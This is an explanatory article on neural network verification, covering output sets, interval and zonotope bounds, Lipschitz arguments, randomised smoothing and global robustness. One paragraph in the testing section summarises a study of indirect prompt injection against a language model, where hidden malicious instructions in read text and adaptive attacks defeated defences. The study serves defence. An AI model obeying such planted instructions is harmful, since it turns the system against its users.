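# Neural networks evaluated on sets of inputs: approximation, reachability and verification

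## What does it mean to run a neural network on a set of inputs?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list of numbers, such as a score for each thing the image might show. Normally, we run it on one input and compute one output. But many claims about networks in safety-critical work cover far more than one input, such as the claim that no slightly brighter copy of a stop sign changes the classification, or that a robot's controller never steers right when there is an obstacle on the right. Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to prove such claims mathematically. Its basic object is the set of all outputs that a network produces for inputs in a given region. A computer can rarely write that set down exactly, so in practice it works with a larger, simpler set that contains it.

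### Networks as functions

The textbook treatment by Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network as a graph in which each node performs one operation on the numbers that arrive along its incoming edges. In a feed-forward network the edges form no cycles, so numbers pass from the inputs to the outputs once and the computation stops. Two kinds of operation do nearly all the work. An affine operation multiplies its inputs by constants and adds a further constant. An activation function then bends the result, and without it any stack of affine operations would collapse into a single affine operation. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

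$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others unchanged. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one affine operation and one ReLU, and computes $f(x) = \max(0, 2x+1)$. Real networks arrange thousands or millions of such nodes in layers, but the graph of any network built from affine operations and ReLUs still consists of finitely many flat pieces joined at their edges. A classifier network has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output.

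### The output set

Given a function $f$ and a set $S$ of inputs, the collecting semantics of $f$ sends $S$ to the set of all the outputs:

$$f(S) = \{\, f(x) : x \in S \,\}$$

For $f(x) = \max(0, 2x+1)$ and $S = [-1, 1]$, the output set is $[0, 3]$. Every input in $S$ below $-\tfrac12$ maps to 0, and the inputs from $-\tfrac12$ to 1 produce every value from 0 to 3.

Two networks that agree at every input have the same output set for every input set $S$, even if their weights and layers differ. If a network applies $g$ and then $h$, its output set is exactly $h(g(S))$, so passing exact sets from layer to layer would give the exact output set.

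If a continuous network has a single output, its output set on a closed box is an interval, called the output range, and its lowest and highest values describe it completely. This is because a continuous function on a connected region, such as a box, takes every value between its lowest and its highest. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) use this fact in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*.

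The literature has several names for the same object. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) calls it the direct image map of $f$, *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) calls it the exact output set, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls it the output reachable set. "Reachable set" better describes something slightly different, all the states that a system running in a loop can enter over time.

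The idea of a collecting semantics comes from the analysis of ordinary computer programs, in particular the theory that Cousot and Cousot presented in *Abstract interpretation* (1977). A program's standard semantics describes its individual executions, while its collecting semantics describes the property of those executions being analyzed. In the 1977 paper, that property was the set of states the program can reach from its initial states. The paper used the term "static semantics"; the present name came later, according to Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* (2008).

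An early example shows how a computed set can be larger than the true one. In *History of Abstract Interpretation*, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021) date the start of the method to a report that Patrick and Radhia Cousot wrote in French in September 1975. One program in the report sets a variable $j$ to 1 and adds 1 as long as $j \le 10$. At the head of the loop $j$ takes the values 1 to 11, and on exit it equals 11. The Cousots' procedure returned $[1, +\infty]$ for the head of the loop and $[11, +\infty]$ for the exit, because it replaces a growing bound with infinity to finish in finite time. These intervals contain the true values but are much too large. A feed-forward network is easier to analyze in this respect because it has no loop, so no bound has to be replaced with infinity. According to Albarghouthi, researchers began applying interval methods to networks in 2018.

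### Robustness and safety as one inclusion

What should a verifier prove about a network? For a sorting program or a cryptographic routine one can write down the correct answer mathematically and prove that the program always returns it. Nobody can write down such a definition for recognising cats. Verification of networks therefore settles for partial properties, which say that whenever the input satisfies one condition the output satisfies another. Let $S$ be the set of inputs that satisfy the first condition and $Y$ the set of outputs that satisfy the second. The property is then a single inclusion:

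$$f(S) \subseteq Y$$

To define local robustness, suppose a network $f$ gives class $c$ to an input $x$, and let $\varepsilon > 0$. Let $S$ be the set of inputs that differ from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. This set is a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which measures the largest change in any one coordinate. It is also a box, because each coordinate $i$ can take any value in $[x_i - \varepsilon, x_i + \varepsilon]$ independently of the others. Let $Y$ be the set of output vectors whose largest entry is entry $c$. The network is locally robust at $x$ exactly when $f(S) \subseteq Y$. Since $c$ is the class the network assigns, which may not be the correct class, a network can be locally robust at an input it misclassifies.

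Safety properties differ only in the choice of $S$ and $Y$. Albarghouthi gives an example from the work of Katz and colleagues on a network that steers an aircraft away from other aircraft. The network scores each manoeuvre and selects the one with the lowest score. One property concerns an intruding aircraft that is far away and slow. $S$ contains all inputs in which the distance is at least 55,947 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. $Y$ contains all score vectors in which "do nothing" scores below 1,500.

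A few properties compare the output with the input. Suppose a network predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum, and its users want the predicted energy never to exceed the present energy. No fixed set $Y$ of predictions can express this requirement, but the users can append the comparison to the network. They define $g(x)$ as the energy of the predicted state minus the energy of $x$, and check that $g(S)$ contains no positive numbers. Ruan and colleagues use this general approach by attaching a function to the network's outputs and computing its least and greatest values over the input set. Different choices of function give safety, output range and a robustness measure.

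The definition of output reachability verification in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* requires the network's set of outputs on $S$ to equal $Y$, not just to be included in it. Every output in $Y$ must therefore come from some input in $S$. A safety claim needs only inclusion, because it does no harm if some permitted outputs never occur.

### Boxes in place of arbitrary sets

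We cannot check $f(S) \subseteq Y$ by running the network on every member of $S$ if $S$ is a box of real inputs with nonzero width, because the box contains infinitely many points. A computer can represent only finitely many of them, but there can still be far too many to try. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so trying just two brightness values per pixel would take $2^{784}$ runs, or about $10^{236}$.

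Abstract interpretation avoids enumeration by restricting attention to sets of a shape that a computer can store. Such a family of shapes is an abstract domain. The simplest useful one for networks consists of boxes, each of which needs only a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ per coordinate. Two functions connect boxes with arbitrary sets:

- Abstraction, $\alpha$, sends a set $S$ to the smallest box that contains it. The bounds in coordinate $i$ are the least and greatest values (strictly, the infimum and supremum) that coordinate $i$ takes on $S$.
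- Concretisation, $\gamma$, sends a stored list of bounds back to the set of points that satisfy them.

Replacing a set with the smallest box that contains it can add points. For example, the smallest box containing the diagonal of the unit square, the set of all $(x, x)$ with $0 \le x \le 1$, is the whole square, so the information that the two coordinates are equal is lost. The $\ell_\infty$ balls used in local robustness are already boxes, so they lose nothing at this step, and losses arise later, inside the network.

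Each operation of the network now needs a counterpart that takes boxes to boxes. Write $N^{\#}(B)$ for the box that results from running the counterparts of all of a network $N$'s operations, in order, on an input box $B$. The requirement on $N^{\#}$ is soundness:

$$N(\gamma(B)) \subseteq \gamma(N^{\#}(B))$$

The computation is sound if the computed set contains the true output set. The computed set may contain more, so it is called an over-approximation. If a soundly computed set lies inside $Y$, this proves that the true output set does too. Soundness is convenient to establish because it can be checked one operation at a time. If the box entering an operation contains every value that can arrive there, and the operation's counterpart on boxes is sound, then the box leaving it contains every value that can leave. Repeating this argument node by node establishes soundness for the whole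 network.

### The interval rules

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, build networks from constants, input coordinates, sums, multiplication by a constant, and an activation function $t$. This short list is enough to express standard feed-forward and convolutional networks. A constant $c$ becomes the interval $[c, c]$, and input $i$ becomes $[l_i, u_i]$. The remaining rules are:

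$$[p, q] + [r, s] = [\,p + r,\; q + s\,]$$

$$c \cdot [l, u] = [\,\min(cl, cu),\; \max(cl, cu)\,]$$

$$t([l, u]) = [\,t(l),\; t(u)\,] \quad \text{for } t \text{ increasing}$$

Each rule has a one-line proof. For addition, if $p \le a \le q$ and $r \le b \le s$, then adding the inequalities gives $p + r \le a + b \le q + s$. Multiplication needs the minimum and maximum because a negative constant reverses the order of the endpoints; for example, $-1 \cdot [0, 1]$ is $[-1, 0]$. The activation rule works because an increasing function preserves order, so its value at any point of $[l, u]$ lies between its values at the two ends. ReLU never decreases, and neither does the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the S-shaped activation common in older networks. The whole method, called interval analysis, tracks two numbers at each node instead of one, so it takes very little computation.

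Sometimes it is also exact. Wang and colleagues take the network $\sigma(x_1 + 0.5x_2)$ with $x_1$ in $[0, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.6, 1]$. The rules give $[0.3, 0.5]$ for $0.5x_2$, then $[0.3, 1.5]$ for the sum, then $[\sigma(0.3), \sigma(1.5)]$, roughly $[0.57, 0.82]$. The inputs $(0, 0.6)$ and $(1, 1)$ produce the two endpoints, so this is the true output range. An analysis is precise when its bounds equal the true range, and this one is precise because each input appears only once in the formula.

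### A true property that interval analysis cannot prove

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

At most one of the two differences is positive, so $N$ computes the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$. On the unit square $[0, 1]^2$, the output is 0 when the inputs are equal and reaches its maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the true output range is $[0, 1]$.

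The interval calculation runs as follows.

1. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[0, 1] + [-1, 0] = [-1, 1]$, and so does $x_2 - x_1$.
2. Applying ReLU to $[-1, 1]$ gives $[0, 1]$ for each term.
3. Adding the terms gives $[0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2]$.

The property "the output is at most 1.5" is true, since the output always stays well below 1.5. But the calculation does not prove it, because the computed set $[0, 2]$ contains numbers above 1.5.

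The overestimate comes entirely from step 3. The intervals in steps 1 and 2 are exact, since each difference ranges over $[-1, 1]$ and each ReLU term over $[0, 1]$. The addition rule treats the two terms as independent, so it allows both to equal 1 at the same time. That would require $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 - x_1 = 1$ together, which is impossible. The pairs of values that the two ReLUs can jointly produce form an L, made of the bottom and left edges of the unit square. The smallest box containing the L is the full square, and its corner $(1, 1)$ gives the upper bound of 2. Albarghouthi gives a simpler example, a network that computes $x + (-x)$. Its output is always 0, but on $[0, 1]$ the rules return $[-1, 1]$. Using shapes that record relations between coordinates, or dividing the input box into smaller boxes, can recover some of the lost precision.

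Networks that compute the same function have the same true range, but their computed ranges can differ. The network $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - x_1 + x_2$ also computes the distance between the inputs, with one ReLU fewer, and the rules give it $[0, 2] + [-1, 0] + [0, 1] = [-1, 3]$ on the unit square. The network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - N)$ has the same outputs as $N$ on the square, because $N$ never exceeds 1 there. Its extra ReLU removes the spurious part of the interval. The rules give $1 - [0, 2] = [-1, 1]$, ReLU makes that $[0, 1]$, and subtracting from 1 gives $[0, 1]$, which is precise. This network's interval may not be precise on a smaller set, however. If both inputs range only over $[0, 0.5]$, the true range shrinks to $[0, 0.5]$ but the interval stays at $[0, 1]$.

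### Measuring the gap

To say how loose a bound is, one needs a distance between sets. The usual choice is the Hausdorff distance, the smallest $r$ such that every point of each set lies within $r$ of some point of the other. (For sets without their boundary points, "smallest" becomes an infimum.) As a formula, for bounded sets $A$ and $B$,

$$d_H(A, B) = \max\Big( \sup_{a \in A} \inf_{b \in B} \|a - b\|,\; \sup_{b \in B} \inf_{a \in A} \|a - b\| \Big)$$

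where the first term finds the point of $A$ farthest from $B$ and the second finds the point of $B$ farthest from $A$. Between two closed intervals it is simply the larger of the gap between their lower ends and the gap between their upper ends. The true range $[0, 1]$ is therefore at distance 1 from the $[0, 2]$ of the original network, at distance 2 from $[-1, 3]$ and at distance 0 from the clipped network's interval.

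A small Hausdorff distance does not imply soundness. The interval $[0, 0.9]$ is at distance only 0.1 from the true range, much closer than $[0, 2]$, but it cannot be used to prove that the output stays below 0.95 because it leaves out outputs that occur.

### Unproved and false

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a verifier can return one of three answers: the property holds, it is violated, or the result is unknown. The interval $[0, 2]$ computed for the original network can lead to any of these answers, depending on the property.

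| Claim about $N$ on the unit square | Truth | What $[0, 2]$ establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The output is at most 2 | True | Holds |
| The output is at most 1.5 | True | Unknown |
| The output is at most 0.5 | False: the input $(1, 0)$ gives 1 | Unknown |
| The output is at least 3 | False at every input | Violated |

In the two middle rows, one claim is true and the other false, but in both cases the computed interval lies partly inside the allowed set and partly outside it. Failing to prove a property therefore does not show that any input violates it. Refuting "at most 0.5" requires a counterexample such as $(1, 0)$, while proving "at most 1.5" requires a tighter analysis. If the computed set lies entirely outside the allowed set, as in the last row, every input violates the property, so the over-approximation is enough to refute it.

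In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a sound verifier is only required to be right when it answers "holds". If the verifier is also complete, it must be right when it answers "violated" too, and it never answers "unknown". A sound but incomplete tool may therefore report a violation that does not exist, known in program analysis as a false alarm.

The same problem affects a common test for robustness. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) defines local robustness using intervals, requiring the lower bound of the true class's score to exceed the upper bound of every other class's score. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for the class to stay the same. Suppose that, as some quantity $s$ runs from 0 to 1, one class scores $s + 0.1$ and its only rival scores $s$. The intervals $[0.1, 1.1]$ and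 $[0, 1]$ overlap almost entirely, but the first class still wins at every input. These intervals are exact, so tighter bounds on the separate scores are impossible. Bounding the difference between the scores, which is always 0.1, proves that the first class always wins.

Cousot points out that no tool can be complete for programs in general, because the questions are undecidable. Feed-forward ReLU networks are an exception because they have finitely many linear pieces, and a verifier can in principle examine every one. Wang and colleagues note that methods based on logical and integer-programming solvers can be both sound and complete on such networks, but require too much computation to scale to large ones.

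## Why are checks at single inputs not enough for robustness or safety?

Since complete verification is so expensive, it is natural to ask whether testing could replace it. A tester runs the network on chosen inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. In the notation of the previous section, a failed test shows that

$$\exists x \in S:\; f(x) \notin Y$$

while robustness and safety claim the opposite:

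$$\forall x \in S:\; f(x) \in Y$$

Passed tests alone cannot prove that a network is robust or safe on a whole box of real inputs, although one failing input is enough to disprove it. The same is true of adversarial attacks, which are tests whose inputs are chosen by an algorithm that searches for failures. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found no failing input.

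### How random tests miss a failure

Suppose a network has ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and fails only inside a cube of side 0.1. The cube spans a tenth of each input's range, so it fills only $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$ of the input space. A million random tests have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it. A tester would need about 30 billion tests for a 95% chance.

If $n$ random tests all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below roughly $3/n$, provided that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker does not draw inputs from that distribution. Suppose the correct class's lead over its rivals shrinks steadily as the input approaches the bad cube. An attacker can estimate the slope of that lead with eleven runs, one at the current input and one more for a small change to each of the ten coordinates, and then move the input in the direction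 that reduces the lead. A few dozen such steps take a few hundred runs and may well reach a failure that a billion random tests would probably miss.

### Accuracy under known attacks

Researchers usually measure robustness by attacking the network on a test set. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes the standard measure, robust accuracy, as accuracy under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient while staying within a permitted distance of the original input. If the attack misses a failure, the input still counts as robust. Apart from sampling error, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound.

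The upper bound has often been far too high. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a machine learning conference that year. Seven relied on making the gradient useless for finding failing inputs, which still existed. Once the attacks took account of this, accuracy was between 0 and 9% for six of the seven and 55% for the other, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Researchers later broke all thirteen defences in another set, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this cycle of new defences and successful attacks as persistent.

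Recent papers are more careful, but the problem remains. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a defence with 86.81% accuracy on unattacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Accuracy fell to 81.81% under an attack that uses only the network's scores, and to 76.10% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. It kept falling as the number of attack steps increased, and the paper does not treat even its results on a stronger set of attacks as a worst case.

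*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found something similar for a language model that reads text containing hidden malicious instructions. Attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as unadapted ones in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. In the other eight, the unadapted attack did better, possibly because the defence gave the adapted search a poor signal, so even testing with an attack designed for the defence can underestimate the danger.

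A network that passes such tests can be robust even if no one has proved it. Adversarial training, which adds the attacks' successful inputs to the training data, has held up fairly well empirically, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. But when an attack fails on some inputs, we can't tell from that failure which of them are safe.

### Filling the gaps between test points

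Finitely many runs can cover a whole region if we also know how fast the output can change. A function $f$ with one output has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Suppose the network has Lipschitz constant $L$ and every input in the region lies within $h$ of some test point. The output at any input in the region then differs from the output at the nearest test point by at most $Lh$. If the outputs at all the test points are at least $Lh$ below a safety limit, the output doesn't exceed the limit anywhere in the region.

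This can prove that $N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ is at most 1.5 on the unit square, which interval analysis failed to prove in the previous section. The smallest Lipschitz constant of $N$ in $\ell_\infty$ distance is 2, because $x_1 - x_2$ changes by at most $2h$ when each input changes by at most $h$. A single run at the centre of the square gives an output of 0, and every point of the square is within 0.5 of the centre. The output is therefore at most $0 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1$ on the whole square.

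Sampling slopes at many points gives only a lower bound on $L$, since the network may be steeper between them. A standard way to get an upper bound is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. In $N$, the first layer can double an $\ell_\infty$ distance, a ReLU never increases one, and the final addition can double it again, so the product is 4. With $L = 4$, the single run proves only that the output is at most 2. Running $N$ at the four points whose coordinates are each 0.25 or 0.75 gives outputs of at most 0.5 and reduces $h$ to 0.25, so the bound becomes $0.5 + 4 \times 0.25 = 1.5$, which is just enough.

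In two dimensions the extra runs take almost no time. But for ten inputs between 0 and 1, $h = 0.05$ requires ten values per coordinate, or $10^{10}$ points. A machine that runs the network a million times a second would take just under three hours. If the bound on $L$ is twice as large as it should be, $h$ must be halved, the number of points grows by a factor of 1,024, and the job takes about four months. The method is infeasible for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels. Even $h = 0.25$ requires two values per pixel, or $2^{784}$ points.

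Local robustness can be proved without checking a grid of inputs. If the correct class leads by a margin $m$ at $x$, and its lead over each rival has Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the class cannot change within a distance of $m/L$. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, note that a Lipschitz bound gives a certified region in this way. The difficulty is again finding a tight bound $L$. Cohen and colleagues report that bounds on the constant for the whole input space tend to be very loose on expressive networks, and that computing the constant near one input is intractable in general.

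### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by replacing the network with a function whose smoothness is known in advance. Given any classifier $f$, define a new classifier $g$ that returns the class $f$ gives most often when normally distributed noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

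The noise is independent in each coordinate and has standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the most likely class has probability at least $p_A$, with $p_A > \tfrac12$. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ returns the same class at every input closer to $x$ than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

in $\ell_2$ distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, for example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and the radius is about 0.64.

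The proof looks for the worst possible $f$. Fix a shift $\delta$ of the input and consider all classifiers that give the top class with probability $p_A$ under noise centred at $x$. The one that gives it least often after the shift divides the space in two with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its probability for the top class after the shift is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

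which stays above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Since even the worst classifier keeps its majority within this distance, every other one does too. The argument assumes nothing about the architecture of $f$ and never passes a set through it.

We cannot compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, but we can estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an input to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on that class's probability. The procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which $g$ was not robust. The guarantee covers the infinitely many inputs within the returned radius, and the number of samples does not depend on the number of input coordinates.

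Sampling works here, even though random tests missed the bad cube, because the claim is now about $g$, and a tiny region where $f$ fails hardly affects a majority vote. In ten dimensions with $\sigma = 0.5$, the cube of side 0.1 can change a class's probability by only about $10^{-11}$. The original network $f$ still fails in the cube, so anyone relying on the certificate has to use $g$.

Certification by smoothing is slow and covers few images at large radii. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of test images, and it was both right and certified within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. In use, $g$ has to be estimated from samples, and the procedure abstains if the vote is too close, so an attacker can try to force abstentions.

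The noise also determines the shape of the region. Cohen and colleagues show that, if the class probabilities are all we know about $f$, normal noise certifies exactly an $\ell_2$ ball. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and the largest $\ell_\infty$ box inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 allows each of them to change by only about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level on the usual 255-level scale. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that certify other shapes, as well as results on the limits of smoothing.

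### The region someone has to write down

A guarantee over a region covers only the inputs in that region, so its usefulness depends on how well the region matches the changes we care about. Albarghouthi gives the example of an image $c$ that should keep its class when it becomes slightly brighter or darker. He represents these changes as a box in which each pixel may differ from $c$ by at most 0.1.

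The box contains many images besides brighter and darker copies of $c$. Changing the brightness evenly adds the same number $t$ to every pixel, so these copies lie on a line segment through $c$. The smallest box around the segment lets every pixel change independently, and most of its members look like $c$ with faint noise. A network that fails on the noisy images may still handle every change in brightness correctly. An image brightened evenly by 0.2 lies outside the box, so a proof for the box does not cover it.

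For brightness changes, we can add an affine operation in front of the network that computes $c + t(1, \dots, 1)$, and treat $t$ as the only input. The region is then the interval $[-0.1, 0.1]$, and 1,000 evenly spaced test points are enough to put every value of $t$ within 0.0001 of one of them. A grid is therefore practical again if we have a Lipschitz bound in $t$.

Another of Albarghouthi's examples is a handwritten 7 with a spurious dot, perhaps a drop of ink. The dot turns a few white pixels black, so the image is far outside the box of width 0.1. If we let every pixel change by 1, the box contains every possible image, and only a network that gives all images the same class is robust on it. A better box lets only the pixels under the dot change. A dot of 3 by 3 pixels can occupy 676 positions in an MNIST image, so 676 of these smaller boxes cover every position.

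Other changes are harder to describe. Replacing words with synonyms gives a finite list of sentences, which a verifier could check one by one if the list is short enough. For a malware detector, we would like the answer to stay the same for every similar program that does the same thing, but we can't describe that set by giving a range for each input number. Albarghouthi, among others, argues that specifying a property is harder than verifying it. He points out that even for images, we would also want robustness to changes such as rotation, contrast and white balance, and have to choose among them.

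### Properties of pairs

Local robustness has a further limit. Each proof covers the neighbourhood of one known input, so proofs for 10,000 test images do not cover an image that arrives tomorrow. Global robustness asks for the same stability everywhere. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for one output of a network $N$ on a box $\Omega$ of inputs:

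$$\forall x, x' \in \Omega:\quad \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |N(x) - N(x')| \le \delta$$

Their example is an adaptive cruise control, whose actions should not change drastically between similar situations.

The output set $N(\Omega)$ does not decide whether this holds. On $[0, 1]$, the functions

$$A(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x - 1)$$

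have the same output set, $[0, 1]$. But if the input moves by 0.001, $A$ changes by 0.001, while $B$ can go all the way from 0 to 1. Knowing the exact output range on every box of side $\varepsilon$ would settle the question, since any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other share such a box, but there are infinitely many of these boxes. Global robustness is a condition on pairs of runs, which computer scientists call a 2-safety property. The Lipschitz condition is another condition on pairs, and so is monotonicity, such as the requirement that a predicted house price never falls as the floor area grows.

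A classifier that uses two classes on a connected region cannot give the same class to every pair of nearby inputs, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore require the same class only when the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs, where confidence is the highest class probability that the network outputs.

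Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, propose a weaker condition that applies only when the network is confident about both inputs. They compare the two conditions on a classifier with scores $x$ and 0, a confidence threshold of 0.75 and $\varepsilon = 1.5$. The classifier's decision boundary is at 0, and its confidence reaches 0.75 about 1.1 away on either side. The inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are 1.5 apart and get different classes, so the 2024 condition fails. But confident inputs of different classes are at least about 2.2 apart, so the weaker condition holds. The appropriate condition depends on what happens to low-confidence answers, and the weaker one makes sense if a person reviews them.

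One can verify such properties by analysing two copies of the network together. The combined network takes the pair $(x, x')$ and returns $(N(x), N(x'))$, and it can also subtract one output from the other. A property of pairs of runs then becomes an ordinary inclusion for one larger network, so the set-based view applies again. The 2024 paper uses this construction, called self-composition, with Marabou, an existing verifier for single runs.

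However, bounding the copies separately and then subtracting gives loose bounds. For $B$ on $[0, 1]$, the interval rules give $[0, 1000] - [0, 999] = [-999, 1000]$ for each copy, and $[-1999, 1999]$ for their difference. Even subtracting the exact ranges of the copies would give $[-1, 1]$. Tracking the difference itself from the start works much better. Let $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

1. The two inputs differ by at most 0.0001 in either direction. Multiplying by 1,000 makes this $[-0.1, 0.1]$ at the input of each ReLU, and the constant $-1$ cancels because both copies subtract it.
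2. If two numbers differ by $d$, their ReLUs differ by something between 0 and $d$. Both differences therefore stay in $[-0.1, 0.1]$.
3. Subtracting them gives $[-0.2, 0.2]$.

The true difference is at most 0.1, so the bound is still twice as large as it needs to be, but it is small enough to be useful. In a similar case from the 2026 paper, two identical copies receive the same input. Subtracting their separate bounds gives $[-1, 1]$, while tracking the difference gives exactly 0.

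If a verifier divides the input region into parts and compares only nearby inputs within the same part, it misses pairs that straddle a boundary, so its proof is unsound. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by letting the parts overlap so that every pair of nearby inputs lies together in at least one part.

In 2017, the available verifiers could not handle global robustness, according to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023). The networks in the 2024 paper had up to 50 neurons. By 2026, Athavale and colleagues could verify a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs over its whole normalised input space. The network recognises human activities from sensor readings. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a confidence threshold of 0.6, proving the stricter condition took 1.4 seconds, but with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the tool ran out of memory. On an aircraft collision-avoidance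 network with 300 ReLUs and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it took almost two hours at a threshold of 0.7 and reached the two-hour limit at 0.6. Fukuda and colleagues tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases by the sign of the difference between the two copies at a chosen neuron. Across 817 problems, this solved more than splitting on individual neurons did, but their method is still incomplete.

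## How do verifiers bound the output set, and where do the bounds become loose?

Two ideas made the bounds for pairs of runs useful: keeping track of how quantities are related, and splitting a hard problem into cases. They also tighten the bounds for a single run. On the unit square, interval analysis gives $[0, 2]$ for the network

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

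although the true range is $[0, 1]$, because a box cannot record that at most one of the two ReLUs is positive. Richer set representations record more of these relations but take more computation. Splitting then removes much of the looseness that remains.

### Stable and unstable ReLUs

A box stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Applying a ReLU to each coordinate of a box gives another box, so ReLU layers add no looseness. The bounds become loose in affine layers, which can turn a box into a slanted shape. Any box that contains this shape also contains points outside it.

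Zonotopes, linear bounds, star sets and quadratic constraints all handle affine layers exactly and lose precision only at ReLUs whose input could have either sign. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU returns $z$, and if $u \le 0$, it returns 0. In both cases it is affine on the whole region and is called stable. Only an unstable ReLU, with $l < 0 < u$, needs an approximation. How loose the bounds are therefore depends heavily on how many ReLUs are unstable and how wide their intervals are.

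### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes every neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1:

$$z_i = c_i + \sum_j g_{ij}\, e_j, \qquad e_j \in [-1, 1]$$

The verifier stores the centres $c_i$ and the coefficients $g_{ij}$. Since all neurons use the same unknowns $e_j$, the coefficients record how the neurons vary together. An affine layer acts on the centres and coefficients. On the unit square, for example, $x_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_1$ and $x_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_2$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is $\tfrac12 e_1 - \tfrac12 e_2$, and $x_2 - x_1$ is exactly its negative.

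The bent graph of an unstable ReLU does not fit this format. The usual remedy encloses it in a parallelogram, whose top edge joins the graph's endpoints $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ and whose bottom edge runs parallel to it through the origin. Inside the parallelogram,

$$y = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \quad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u - l)}$$

where the new unknown $e_{\text{new}}$ covers the distance between the two edges. Both ReLUs in $N$ have inputs in $[-1, 1]$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $\mu = \tfrac14$. Adding their outputs gives

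$$\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_3 + \tfrac12(x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_4 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 e_3 + \tfrac14 e_4$$

The inputs cancel, so the result ranges over exactly $[0, 1]$. But zonotopes are not always tighter than boxes. The zonotope's bounds for each ReLU on its own are $[-\tfrac12, 1]$, looser than the $[0, 1]$ from interval analysis, because the parallelogram includes negative outputs.

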